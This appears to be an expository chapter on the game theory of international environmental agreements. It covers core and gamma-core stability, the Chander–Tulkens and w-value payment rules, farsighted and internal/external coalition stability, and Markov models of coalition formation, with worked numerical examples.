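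The EU can adopt most climate laws by qualified majority rather than unanimity. This requires the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. In practice, ministers seek wider agreement. Data from the political scientist Frank Haege, covering the Council of the EU's work in general and not only climate policy, show that it decided by consensus in 75% of cases when it had 12 members, 82% when it had 15 and 86% when it had 25. Haege argues that consensus can be a by-product of governments' attempts to build groups large enough to block a decision.

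The EU set its latest climate targets partly by majority vote and partly by unanimity. In November 2025, environment ministers backed a 90% cut in net emissions from 1990 levels by 2040, although several governments, including those of Poland and Hungary, voted against it. To win enough support, ministers agreed that foreign carbon credits could cover up to 5 percentage points of the cut, and they backed a one-year delay to a new carbon price on heating and road fuels. Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament settled on the same 90% target that December. The 2035 pledge that the EU submits to the United Nations needed every government's consent, and ministers agreed on a range of 66.25% to 72.5% instead of a single number.

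## Testing whether the grand coalition holds

Even if every member would honor the agreement, a group of members might do better by leaving it together. In the four-region example, the grand coalition produces a total of 32, and no other structure produces more than 26. The grand coalition holds only if it can divide the 32 so that no group would get more by leaving.

### The core

The usual test in cooperative game theory is the core. Write v(S) for the worth of a group S, the most its members could earn between them if they left. A division that gives xᵢ to each player i is in the core if the xᵢ add up to the grand coalition's welfare and

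Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S)

for every group S, where the sum runs over the group's members. A group that gets less than v(S) can block the division by leaving. Tulkens (2014), in *Internal vs. core coalitional stability in the environmental externality game*, points out that the test applies only to the grand coalition. If no division passes, the core is empty, and the test does not predict which smaller coalitions would form instead.

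In a market for ordinary goods, a coalition's worth v(S) depends only on what its members own, but in a pollution game it also depends on how much everyone else emits, and so on which coalitions the others form. A partition function gives a coalition's worth for each way the other players could group themselves. The core is defined with a single worth for each coalition, so the modeller has to predict what the players outside it will do.

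### What leavers expect from the others

Under the alpha and beta forecasts, the outsiders harm the leavers as much as they can. Under alpha, the leavers get what they can guarantee themselves by choosing first, and under beta they get what they can by choosing after the outsiders. The order makes no difference in a pollution game, because the most harmful choice is always to emit as much as possible. Chander and Tulkens (1995), in *A Core-Theoretic Solution for the Design of Cooperative Agreements on Transfrontier Pollution*, cap each country's emissions at the level it would choose if pollution did no harm. With this cap, hostile outsiders in the identical-regions example would abate nothing.

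The gamma forecast is that the outsiders split into singletons and each does what is best for itself. Under the delta forecast, they stay together as one coalition and adjust to the departure. A modeller could also assume that they don't react at all and keep abating as before. For four identical regions, these forecasts give each leaver the following payoffs, compared with 8 in the grand coalition:

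| What the others do | One region leaves | Two leave together | Three leave together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate nothing (alpha, beta) | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Act alone (gamma) | 3.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Stay together (delta) | 9.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Keep abating 4 each | 12.5 | 10 | 8.5 |

If the regions outside a departing group each act alone, no group gains by leaving an equal division. Many unequal divisions are also stable, with a region's payoff anywhere from 3.5 to 15.5. If the outsiders abate nothing, that range widens to between 0.5 and 18.5. If they stay together, as the delta forecast assumes, the core is empty because each of the four regions would need at least 9.5, for a total of 38, which is more than the coalition has to divide. With three regions, the only division that survives the delta forecast gives each region 4.5, and with more than three, no division survives.

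The alpha and beta forecasts make the grand coalition look stable by assuming that outsiders will hurt themselves to punish a group that leaves. Ray and Vohra point out that writing this punishment into the agreement would not help, since nobody would believe the others would carry it out.

Chander and Tulkens originally defended the gamma forecast as pessimistic. When other players form a coalition, they cut their emissions and everyone else benefits, so a leaver does worst if nobody else cooperates. In Fan and Wang's four-agent example, agent 1 gets 14.620 if the other three act alone and between 14.740 and 15.079 if any of them cooperate. But a group that would lose by leaving in the worst case might still gain in a more likely one, so a modeller also has to ask whether the others would split up.

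Chander and Tulkens later argued that they would do so if the leaver was important, either because it had a lot to abate or because it paid for much of the abatement. The four-agent example partly supports them. If agent 1 leaves, the other three lose by acting as one, so they have an immediate reason to split. If any other agent leaves, the remaining three do better together:

| Agent that leaves | Other three together | Other three apart | Leaver's payoff if they stay together | Leaver's payoff if they split |
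|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.238 | 9.664 | 15.079 | 14.620 |
| 2 | 26.907 | 21.728 | 6.090 | 2.556 |
| 3 | 27.857 | 23.951 | 5.245 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 19.228 | 17.509 | 10.806 | 6.775 |

The four payoffs for leaving a group that stays together add up to 37.220, more than the 33.544 that the grand coalition produces. The core is therefore empty here too under the delta forecast.

Treaties differ in whether the other countries go ahead when one refuses to join. Chander cites the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until every current and potential nuclear power has joined. This requirement makes the threat to abandon cooperation explicit, but some of those countries have not joined, and the treaty was still not in force in 2025. Chander also asked whether the other countries would abandon the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to take part. They did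 not, and the protocol entered into force in 2005.

### A payment rule that passes the test

Chander and Tulkens's 1997 theorem gives conditions under which the gamma-core is not empty. Abatement costs must rise at an increasing rate, damages must be linear or convex and depend only on total pollution, and countries must be able to pay one another. Also, either all damages must be linear or all countries must have the same abatement costs.

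The proof constructs a division that no group can block. Let kᵢ be the revenue that country i gives up when everyone moves from acting alone to the efficient emissions, and K the sum of these costs over all countries. Country i then receives

kᵢ − K × d′ᵢ(E) / (d′₁(E) + … + d′ₙ(E)),

with the marginal damages taken at the efficient level of pollution. Each country gets back its own abatement cost and pays a share of everyone's costs in proportion to its marginal damage. The payments add up to zero.

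Countries A, B and C, which voted on a common target in the previous section, have linear damages, so the theorem applies to them. They abate 3, 4 and 7 units respectively on their own, and 14 each in the grand coalition.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff with no agreement | 37.5 | 48 | 73.5 | 159 |
| Payoff in the grand coalition before payments | 28 | 70 | 196 | 294 |
| Extra abatement cost, refunded | 93.5 | 90 | 73.5 | 257 |
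| Share of all extra costs, paid | 55.1 | 73.4 | 128.5 | 257 |
| Payoff after payments | 66.4 | 86.6 | 141 | 294 |

Country A no longer has a reason to refuse, because it receives a net 38.4. Country C pays a net 55 and still gets almost twice what it would get with no agreement.

When damages are linear, no group can do better by leaving the grand coalition. Suppose a group bears a fraction s of all marginal damage. Under the rule, it gets that fraction of the benefit from lower pollution and pays the same fraction of the cost, so it receives a fraction s of the total gain. If the group leaves and cuts emissions on its own, the outsiders don't change theirs. It still gets only a fraction s of the benefit from its cuts, but it now pays their whole cost. Even if it paid only a fraction s of that cost, it would receive a fraction s of the total gain from a smaller programme of cuts, which can't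 exceed the total gain from the efficient programme.

With curved damages this argument fails, because the outsiders respond. *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game* (Helm, 2001) proves that the game is balanced under standard convexity assumptions alone, so the gamma-core is still not empty. The test for balance gives each coalition a weight so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The game is balanced if, for all such weights, the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths is at most the worth of the grand coalition. With four identical regions, for example, each region belongs to three of the four possible trios, so each trio can get a weight of 1/3. Under the gamma forecast a trio is worth 16.5, so the weighted sum is 22, well below the grand coalition's 32.

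Helm's result guarantees that some division passes the test, but the Chander–Tulkens payments may not produce one. So when damages are curved and countries have different abatement costs, a modeller has to check the payments against each group's worth.

### The same rule in the four-agent example

The four agents have curved damages and different revenue functions, so this check is necessary. Moving from acting alone to the efficient emissions costs them 3.469 in revenue, nearly all of it borne by agent 1:

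| Agent | Payoff before payments | Revenue given up | Share of marginal damage | Payment towards total cost | Payoff after payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.778 | 3.541 | 15.0% | 0.519 | 15.800 |
| 2 | 5.923 | 0.031 | 30.0% | 1.039 | 4.915 |
| 3 | 5.609 | −0.178 | 44.9% | 1.558 | 3.872 |
| 4 | 9.233 | 0.075 | 10.1% | 0.352 | 8.957 |

Agent 3 has a negative cost because it emits more in the grand coalition than alone. It pays its share of the total cost plus the 0.178 of extra revenue, and gets no refund.

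Under the rule, every agent and every group does better than it would on its own. The group that comes closest to gaining by leaving is {1,3,4}, which gets 28.629 under the rule and would earn 26.907 on its own. Letting the group move first would raise its earnings outside the coalition only to about 27.05.

### Fan and Wang's w-value

Fan and Wang propose a different division, the w-value, based on a market in emission permits. A modeller can calculate it in four steps:

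1. Find the emissions that each agent chooses when everyone acts alone, and give each agent that many permits.
2. Find the efficient emissions.
3. Set the permit price, t, equal to the sum of all marginal damages at the efficient emissions. Set a separate charge for each agent, Tᵢ, equal to its own marginal damage there.
4. Start with each agent's payoff at the efficient emissions. Add t for every unit by which the agent cuts its own emissions, and subtract Tᵢ for every unit by which total emissions fall.

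In the four-agent example, t is 6.037 and the charges are 0.904, 1.808, 2.712 and 0.613. Agent 1 receives about 5.64 for cutting its emissions by 0.935 and pays about 0.84 for the 0.928 fall in total emissions. Its payoff rises from 12.778 to 17.583. The other three agents end up with payoffs of 4.279, 2.940 and 8.743.

| Agent | Acting alone | Chander–Tulkens rule | w-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.620 | 15.800 | 17.583 |
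| 2 | 2.556 | 4.915 | 4.279 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 3.872 | 2.940 |
| 4 | 6.775 | 8.957 | 8.743 |

Agent 1, the heaviest polluter, gains 2.963 under the w-value and 1.180 under the Chander–Tulkens rule, while every other agent gains more under the Chander–Tulkens rule. Both rules charge agents in proportion to their marginal damage, but the Chander–Tulkens rule refunds the cost of each agent's cuts, while the w-value pays the same price for every unit cut. The first units cost agent 1 less than half that price, so it receives 5.64 for cuts that cost it 3.54 in total.

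The contrast is sharpest when one country pollutes and another suffers, as along a river. Suppose the upstream country can make the efficient cut at a cost of 3, and the cut saves the downstream country 10. Any payment from the downstream country between 3 and 10 leaves both at least as well off as before, so all these payments are in the core. The Chander–Tulkens rule sets the payment at 3, so the downstream country keeps the whole gain. The w-value gives the whole gain to the upstream country if damage is linear, because it sets the payment at 10. Chander and Tulkens acknowledge that their solution strongly favours the victims of pollution and that other core divisions give the polluters more.

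In the example with countries A, B and C, the w-value gives each country 98. Country A, which suffers least from pollution and would abate least on its own, gets 98 instead of 66.4, and C gets 98 instead of 141.

Under the w-value, one more permit is worth 5.13 to agent 1 at the prices above, because it could sell the permit for 6.037 and would pay 0.904 for the larger fall in total emissions. If negotiators based permits on observed emissions, agent 1 would therefore have a reason to pollute more before the talks. The Chander–Tulkens rule gives it a weaker reason to do so, since the extra refund would be worth only about 2.35 per unit. However, that rule also gives a country a reason to understate its marginal damage, because doing so reduces its share of the cost. Understating the damage also lowers the level of abatement that the agreement appears to justify.

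### Stability does not choose between the two

The w-value passes the gamma-core test in the four-agent example by a slightly wider margin than the Chander–Tulkens division. The group closest to leaving is again {1,3,4}, which gets 29.266. Many other divisions pass too, and with the worths that Fan and Wang calculate, they could give agent 1 anything from 14.62 to 23.88.

Fan and Wang's general proof that the w-value lies in the gamma-core has a gap, because it assumes that a group that leaves the grand coalition will emit less than its members would if everyone acted alone. This assumption fails for agents 3 and 4 if they move first, as Fan and Wang's definition allows. The conclusion still holds in the example, because no group comes close to gaining by leaving.

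Fan and Wang also argue that the w-value is the only division that can last. They reason that members would dissolve a coalition before the permits were handed out, because they emit less in it than they would alone and so would receive fewer permits if negotiators started from the coalition's emissions. Any other division, they argue, gives at least one agent less than its w-value, and that agent would withdraw and restart the talks.

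That last step also works against the w-value. Agents 2, 3 and 4 all get less from it than from the Chander–Tulkens rule, so any of them could withdraw and demand the other division. Fan and Wang prove that a suitable allocation of permits can produce any division of the efficient total, including the one that Chander and Tulkens propose, so the w-value gains no advantage from being able to operate through a market. It differs from the other divisions in paying each agent the full permit price for every unit that the agent cuts from its all-alone emissions. A country's view of that choice will depend on whether it mainly pollutes or mainly suffers from pollution.

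### Chander's defence of the gamma forecast

It is harder to explain why the outsiders would split up when they do better together. In Chander's three-country example, a country that leaves the grand coalition gets 3/8 instead of 1/3 if the other two stay together. Those two seem to have good reason to stay together, since each gets 1/8 if they do and 0 if all three countries act alone.

Chander replies that a split need not be permanent. In his two-stage game, each country first announces whether it will cooperate, and then all choose their emissions. If every country agrees to cooperate, the grand coalition forms. If any country refuses, the others cancel their plans to cooperate, all act alone for one period, and the game starts again.

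Suppose country 3 refuses. Countries 1 and 2 can form a pair and get 1/8 each, or they can act alone now and get 1/3 each when the grand coalition forms in the next period. If they value a payoff in the next period at β times the same payoff today, waiting is better when

β/3 > 1/8, or β > 3/8.

Country 3 can work this out, so it expects no free ride and agrees at once. The others do not need to threaten to act against their own interests.

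Chander shows that, with more than three identical countries, members of the largest coalition in any partial structure get less than they would in the grand coalition. If they are patient, they will therefore break up their coalition. The next-largest coalition then has the same reason to break up, and this continues until every country is alone and the grand coalition can form.

The patience required grows with the number of countries. If one of n identical regions refuses to join, the others prefer to wait a period for the grand coalition if

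β > 1 − (2n − 3)/(n − 1)².

Regions will wait for full participation only if their discount factor from one round of talks to the next is above 0.44 when there are four regions, or 0.79 when there are ten. If a failed round delays agreement by five years, ten regions will wait only if they discount the future by less than about 5% a year. A larger coalition loses less when one region stays out, so its members have less to gain by waiting for everyone to join.

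Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, extends the argument to countries that differ. To pass his test, a division must give each country at least what it gets when all act alone. Every partial structure must also contain a coalition of two or more members that earns no more than the division would give them, so that they can break up expecting to do at least as well. In games like this one, where outsiders benefit when others cooperate, the test is stricter than the gamma-core but weaker than the core under the delta forecast. The Chander–Tulkens division and the w-value both pass it in the four-agent example, so farsightedness gives no reason to prefer one over the other either.

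Chander's repeated game has other equilibria. If the countries are impatient, two of them may form a coalition without the third. All three might also refuse to cooperate in every period, since no country can form a coalition by itself. Chander rules this out because the value of the game, w, would have to equal βw, but w = 0 satisfies that condition and is what the countries get when they act alone.

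To choose among the equilibria, he argues that the countries would coordinate on the grand coalition because everyone can see that it is best. In the equilibria with a pair, the three countries get an average of 5/24 each, less than the 1/3 each would get in the grand coalition. To reach one of those equilibria, they would also have to agree in advance on which country was to be the loner, although they make their announcements independently. The argument is reasonable for three identical countries, but it is weaker when the gamma-core contains many divisions, because countries that all favour the grand coalition may still insist on different shares.

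### A loner that commits itself

Ray and Vohra reach a different result because a country in their model can commit to staying out, and the others cannot then bring it back by waiting. With four identical regions, three therefore form a coalition and get 5.5 each, while the fourth stays out and gets 9.5.

This outcome wastes 6 of the 32 that the grand coalition could produce, so all four could gain from a new agreement. Ray and Vohra suggest that the trio could offer the loner 14 to join and keep 18, or 6 each, which is still better than 5.5. This division is also in the gamma-core.

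The trio cannot avoid the problem by making a generous offer in advance. Any division of 32 among four regions gives at least one of them 8 or less, and that region would rather commit to staying out and get at least 9.5. If the others offered 14 to one region before anyone had committed, the remaining three would get 6 each on average, and each would want to be the loner instead. An efficient agreement is therefore possible only after one region has become the loner and the wasteful structure has formed.

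The outcome depends on how hard the commitment is to reverse. Ray and Vohra describe a region that builds factories without pollution controls. If replacing the factories costs too much, the region stays out for good. If it can add the controls later at a moderate cost, it may join after being paid, but only after a period of needless pollution and expense. A commitment could also cost nothing to reverse, such as a declaration before an international court that the region would sign only an agreement that paid it more than it could get by staying out. The final agreement would then be efficient, but the first region to make such a declaration would get a larger share.

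Chander's model and Ray and Vohra's make different assumptions about who can commit to what. A refusal to join lasts for one period in Chander's game, so the others can wait, but it is permanent in Ray and Vohra's, so waiting achieves nothing. A government's refusal to sign a treaty looks more like Chander's case, since a later government can reverse it, while a new fleet of coal-fired power stations looks more like Ray and Vohra's. Ray and Vohra's model doesn't always predict that a country will stay out alone, because a country that leaves must consider how the rest will regroup, and for some numbers of regions this makes leaving unprofitable.

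### Whether every available gain will be taken

Fan and Wang avoid this dispute with Lemma 2, which states that the final equilibrium must be efficient. They prove it by contradiction. If the final equilibrium were inefficient, the grand coalition could produce more welfare and divide the extra so that every agent gained. All agents would agree to this, so the inefficient equilibrium could not have been final.

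The proof shows that a better deal exists, but not that the agents will reach it. It assumes that the grand coalition can always form and act as a player, which is what the test is supposed to establish. It also leaves out time, the cost of negotiating, and commitments that agents cannot undo. In Ray and Vohra's first case, the loner and the trio could all have gained from a different agreement, but the factories have already been built and the agents cannot reverse that commitment.

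The lemma also doesn't specify the starting point from which the agents share the gain. If four identical regions start alone and share the gain equally, each gets 8. If they start from a trio and a loner, splitting the extra 6 equally gives the loner 11 and the others 7 each. A region that expects every inefficient outcome to end in a new agreement therefore has a stronger reason to stay out at first.

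Economists who predict partial cooperation face a similar objection. Chander and Tulkens discuss a 2003 model by Eric Maskin in which players negotiate in sequence and the grand coalition does not form. One of his axioms allows a player to break off communication with others, and Chander and Tulkens ask whether this axiom already assumes the conclusion. They report that Maskin accepts that the grand coalition would form without it. Chander also argues that models predict inefficient coalitions only if they assume shortsighted or very impatient players or restrict how coalitions can form. Ray and Vohra impose such a restriction because a coalition in their model can never change its membership. Lemma 2, however, depends on the opposite assumption, that players can always regroup.

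Small negotiating costs could make Lemma 2 fail. When all four of Fan and Wang's agents act alone, forming the grand coalition would add 9.261 to their total welfare. Once agents 1, 2 and 4 have formed a coalition, adding agent 3 would raise total welfare by only 0.443, or 1.3%. If the new negotiations cost more than that, total welfare would be higher with agent 3 left outside.

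## Testing whether one partial coalition holds

When the grand coalition fails the core test, the modeller must still find out which smaller coalition would hold. Economists in the non-cooperative tradition test coalitions of every size by checking whether any single country would want to leave or join. The basic model has only one coalition, and all other countries act alone.

### The two-stage test

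In the first stage, each country decides whether to join, without knowing what the others will decide. In the second, the coalition and each outsider choose their emissions. The modeller solves the second stage first, to find everyone's payoff under each possible coalition, and then checks two conditions:

- **Internal stability:** no member would get more by leaving if all the other members stayed.
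- **External stability:** no outsider would get more by joining if all the other outsiders stayed out.

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced these conditions in 1983 to study cartels. A cartel that restricts its output raises the price for every firm, so a firm may earn more outside the cartel, where it can sell more at the higher price. A country outside a climate coalition likewise gets cleaner air without paying for the coalition's cuts.

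### Why three regions cooperate

Suppose m of the n identical regions form a coalition. Each member abates m and each outsider abates 1, so total abatement is m² + n − m. A member receives this total minus its cost of m²/2, which comes to m²/2 + n − m. If it leaves, the coalition shrinks to m − 1 and the leaver receives (m − 1)² + n − m + 1/2. It therefore stays if

m²/2 + n − m ≥ (m − 1)² + n − m + 1/2.

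The term n − m cancels, and the rest simplifies to

(m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0.

This holds only for coalitions of up to three members, whatever the number of regions. The payoffs for ten regions are as follows:

| Members | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 235 |
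| 6 | 22 | 39.5 | 290 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 347 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 403 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

A member that leaves gets the outsider's payoff from the row above. A member of a coalition of three gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, but a member of a coalition of four can raise its payoff from 14 to 15.5 by leaving. A pair also passes both tests, because an outsider gets 11.5 whether or not it joins. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) assumes that an indifferent country joins, which leaves three as the only stable size.

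Karp and Simon split the gain from joining into two parts. First, the new member raises its abatement to the existing members' level, which lowers its net payoff. All members then abate one more unit each because the coalition now counts one more region's benefits. In the identical-regions example, the new member loses (m − 2)²/2 in the first step, where m includes the new member, and always gains 1/2 in the second. A third member therefore breaks even, while a fourth would lose 2 and gain only 1/2.

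With ten regions, a coalition of three raises total welfare from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500. The coalition therefore achieves 48/405, or about 12%, of the possible gain. Karp and Simon give a general formula for this share,

12(n − 2) / (n(n − 1)²),

which gives 67% for four regions and 0.12% for a hundred.

Real treaties are much larger. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 members and that more than three-quarters have over five. In his model, countries also invest in green technology and can sign agreements lasting many periods. As long as those agreements cover both emissions and investment, coalitions are still limited to three members, however patient the countries are, because patience makes both membership and free-riding more valuable. Countries can join a treaty that requires little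 of them, so large membership alone is not evidence against the theory.

### Small coalitions and large gains

Barrett found that large coalitions form mainly when there is little to gain from them, a related pattern often called the paradox of cooperation. An example from Karp and Simon shows why this can happen. Each of ten countries can abate up to one unit at a cost of c, and each unit is worth 1 to every country. If c is more than 1, no country will abate alone, but a coalition will abate once it has at least c members.

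Suppose abatement costs each abating country c = 7.5. Eight countries form a coalition, and each gets 8 − 7.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other seven would stop abating and everyone would get nothing, so all eight stay. Total welfare is 20, out of a possible 25. If c falls to 2.5, the possible total triples to 75, but three members are now enough to make abatement worthwhile. Any member beyond the third could leave without stopping the others from abating, so the stable coalition shrinks to three. Total welfare is then 22.5, only an eighth more than before.

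### Costs that do not rise so steeply

Karp and Simon prove that if each unit of abatement is worth the same and marginal costs rise at a constant or increasing rate, no coalition of more than three is stable. If the rate is increasing, the limit is two. Barrett had already found a coalition of two by applying a cost function that others had used to estimate the cost of cutting greenhouse gases.

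But marginal costs can also flatten out. In the identical-regions example, the marginal cost of abating z is z. Suppose a new technology makes it rise only 1/64 as fast beyond z = 9. Each member would still abate 9 in a coalition of nine, but would abate 73 in a coalition of ten. If one of the ten left, the other nine would cut their abatement so sharply that it would gain nothing by leaving. Coalitions of three and ten are both stable, so the regions might get either a small part of the possible gain or all of it.

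Marginal costs can behave this way when countries choose between technologies. Suppose a country can abate one unit by replacing coal with solar power at a cost of 4.3, or half a unit by replacing it with gas at a cost of 0.75. Each unit abated is again worth 1 to every country. If solar is the only option, the stable coalition has five members. If gas is also available, a coalition of two that uses gas is stable, and so is a coalition of eight that uses solar. If one of the eight left, the remaining seven would switch to gas, so the leaver's payoff would fall from 3.7 to 3.5.

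Small changes in cost can change this result. If the cost of solar fell to 4.2, seven countries would be enough to make solar worthwhile. But each would get only 2.8, and a country that left would get 3 because the other six would use gas. Only the coalition of two would be stable. Karp and Simon's result therefore undermines the claim that voluntary coalitions must be small, but doesn't imply that large ones are likely.

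### Curved damages and moving first

The limit of three also depends on linear damages. In the example with five identical countries and curved damages, no coalition is stable when everyone chooses emissions at the same time. Members of a pair do worse than they would alone, and a member of a trio gets −0.184 but could get −0.021 by leaving.

Barrett's model lets the coalition choose first. If the coalition in the five-country example does so, a trio becomes stable:

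| Members | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.250 |
| 2 | −0.244 | −0.180 |
| 3 | −0.165 | 0.084 |
| 4 | −0.039 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.083 | – |

A member that leaves the trio now gets −0.180 instead of −0.165, because the remaining pair cuts its emissions less when it moves first. The trio achieves about 55% of the possible gain.

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved a model of this kind with quadratic functions. They found that if there are more than four countries, exactly one coalition size is stable, and it is two, three or four. Members' welfare is close to its lowest level at that size.

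Their result assumes that every country always emits something. Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph showed in the same year that larger coalitions can be stable when emissions can fall to zero but not below it. For example, if ten countries have the same revenue functions as in the five-country example, damage is 0.5E² instead of 0.1E², and the coalition moves first, the stable size is six. A coalition of four emits enough to make the outsiders stop emitting, while in a coalition of seven the members stop.

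If one of the six leaves, the other five increase their emissions from 0.016 to 0.180 each. The country that leaves sees this before choosing its own emissions, so it emits almost nothing, and its payoff falls from −0.320 to −0.467. The threat of these extra emissions keeps the coalition together, but members gain little from it, since each country would get −0.326 with no coalition. The six reduce total emissions only from 0.909 to 0.820, compared with 0.099 under full cooperation, and achieve about a fifth of the possible gain.

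Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, separate two ways of reducing pollution: producing less, and cleaning up emissions after production. When cleaning up is cheap, outsiders respond more strongly to the coalition's choices, so moving first gives the coalition a larger advantage and more countries join. But each country would clean up much of its pollution even without a coalition, so the coalition adds little. When cleaning up is expensive, a large coalition needs very high damages relative to the benefits of emitting, and its members would then have to remove more pollution than they produced, which the model does not allow.

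### Unequal countries

When countries are identical, every member has the same reason to leave. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012), in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, let countries differ in both what they gain from emitting and what they lose from pollution, and find large stable coalitions even without payments. But Grabisch and colleagues point out that these coalitions must include countries with high marginal benefits from emissions and low marginal damage. Such countries contribute little, so a much larger coalition may barely reduce emissions.

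Diamantoudi (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, reaches a less hopeful result when two types of country differ only in how much they suffer from pollution. Stable coalitions remain very small, and if the difference is large enough, they contain only one type. This difference can even break up a coalition that would be stable if the countries were identical.

Payments can change the result. In Fan and Wang's four-agent example, no coalition is internally stable without them. Agent 1 would leave any coalition it belonged to, and every coalition without agent 1 has at least one other member that would leave. With payments, a coalition can keep its members if its total welfare covers what each of them would get by leaving alone. The table compares these amounts for every coalition that includes agent 1:

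| Coalition | Total welfare of members | Sum of members' payoffs from leaving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 16.854 | 17.176 | −0.322 |
| {1,3} | 15.189 | 14.953 | 0.236 |
| {1,4} | 22.672 | 21.395 | 1.277 |
| {1,2,3} | 19.228 | 23.185 | −3.957 |
| {1,2,4} | 27.857 | 30.022 | −2.165 |
| {1,3,4} | 26.907 | 29.225 | −2.318 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 33.544 | 37.220 | −3.676 |

Coalitions without agent 1 also fail, so only {1,3} and {1,4} can keep their members. The coalition {1,4} holds if agent 4 pays agent 1 between 1.135 and 2.412. This pair achieves 78% of the gain from full cooperation.

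External stability is harder to check when there are payments, because an outsider's decision to join depends on what it would receive as a member. If agent 3 joined {1,4}, the three agents' combined welfare would rise by 0.348, so they could divide it in a way that made all three better off than before. But under any division, at least one member of {1,3,4} would want to leave. Suppose the coalition gives each member what it would get by leaving, plus an equal share of any surplus or shortfall. Agent 3 would then get 3.114 inside and 3.887 outside, so it would not join.

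### Foreseeing further exits

Under internal stability, a country that leaves expects the others to stay, even if the remaining coalition is itself unstable. Under the gamma forecast, it expects the whole coalition to collapse. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis take a position between the two in *International Environmental Agreements: The Role of Foresight* (2002). In their approach, a country considers whether its departure would lead others to leave or join, and compares its current payoff with what it would get once these moves had ended. A coalition is farsightedly stable if no member expects to gain by leaving on this comparison.

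In the identical-regions example, a modeller can find these coalitions by working up from the smallest. Three is stable, as before. A coalition of four is not, because a leaver expects the remaining three to stay together. In a coalition of five, however, a leaver expects one of the remaining four to leave too. With ten regions, it would then get 15.5, less than the 17.5 it gets by staying, so five is stable. In general, if k is a stable size, the next stable size is the smallest m above k for which

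m²/2 − m ≥ k² − k − 1/2.

Starting from three, this gives 5, 8, 12, 18 and so on. Five or eight regions can therefore all cooperate, but if there are four, one stays out.

With ten regions, the largest farsightedly stable coalition has eight members. If one leaves, two more follow, and the first leaver ends up with 29.5 instead of 34. The eight-member coalition raises total welfare to 403 and achieves 76% of the possible gain, compared with 12% for the coalition of three. Both coalitions are stable, and foresight alone does not determine which will form.

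Whether the coalition holds also depends on how quickly exits follow one another. A region that leaves the coalition of eight gets 51.5 while the other seven stay together and 39.5 once only six remain. If each further exit takes one period, the region will stay only if its discount factor is at least about 0.85 per period. If each exit takes four years, the coalition holds at discount rates up to about 4% a year.

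### Coalitions that form one country at a time

Neither test explains how countries reach a stable coalition. Grabisch and colleagues model this as a Markov process, meaning that the chances of each next coalition depend only on the current one. At each step, one country that would gain by joining or leaving does so, and countries with larger gains are more likely to move. The process stops if it reaches a coalition that no country wants to join or leave.

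In the numerical example, countries 1, 2 and 3 are vulnerable to pollution and each suffer damage of 0.025E², while country 4 suffers none. Each country's revenue is αe − e²/2, where α is 6, 5, 4 and 3 for countries 1 to 4, respectively.

| Coalition | Total emissions | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.652 | 11.569 | 6.069 | 1.569 | 4.500 |
| {1,2} | 14.400 | 11.779 | 6.279 | 2.557 | 4.500 |
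| {1,4} | 15.000 | 12.094 | 6.594 | 2.094 | 4.219 |
| {1,2,3} | 12.414 | 12.414 | 6.914 | 2.414 | 4.500 |
| {1,2,4} | 13.333 | 12.667 | 7.167 | 3.333 | 3.611 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 11.250 | 13.412 | 7.912 | 3.412 | 3.076 |

If country 1 goes first, country 2 or 3 gains 0.21 by joining it. Once {1,2} has formed, country 3 would lose 0.143 by joining, and country 4 would have to cut emissions for no benefit, so the process stops. If country 4 goes first, the others are willing to join it because a coalition between country 4 and a vulnerable country cuts country 4's emissions too. But country 4 does better outside and eventually leaves. Every path therefore ends with a coalition of two vulnerable countries, which achieves about a third of the possible gain.

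### Sharing by order of arrival

Grabisch and colleagues divide a coalition's welfare using the Markovian process value, which Ulrich Faigle and Michel Grabisch introduced in 2012. Each time a country joins or leaves, it receives the resulting change in the coalition's worth. If country 1 goes first and country 2 joins, country 1 gets 11.569, its worth alone, and country 2 gets 18.058 − 11.569 = 6.489. If country 2 goes first, country 1 gets 11.989 and country 2 gets 6.069. The whole joint gain of 0.42 therefore goes to whichever country joins second.

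If nobody knows the order in which the countries will join, the Markovian value is an average over the possible paths, weighted by their probabilities. For {1,2}, this gives 11.713 to country 1 and 6.344 to country 2. The better-known Shapley value is also based on what each player adds when it joins, but it weights every order equally, which gives 11.779 and 6.279. Country 1 gets less under the Markovian value because it is more likely to join first.

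The value also determines which paths a farsighted country will accept. Suppose country 4 goes first, countries 1 and 2 join it, and country 4 then leaves. It is credited with 4.5 when it starts the coalition and charged 5.386 when it leaves, for a total of −0.886. Grabisch and colleagues conclude that country 4 would refuse this path, since it gets 4.5 on its own. But this assumes the coalition could collect money from a country that had already left. If country 4 refused to pay, it would still get 4.5.

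### Making it costly to leave

Grabisch and colleagues then add a penalty for leaving, which could be a payment or damage to a country's reputation. Country 4 gains 1.424 by leaving the grand coalition, more than any other member gains by leaving any coalition in the example. If the penalty is at least that large, no country ever leaves and the grand coalition is stable.

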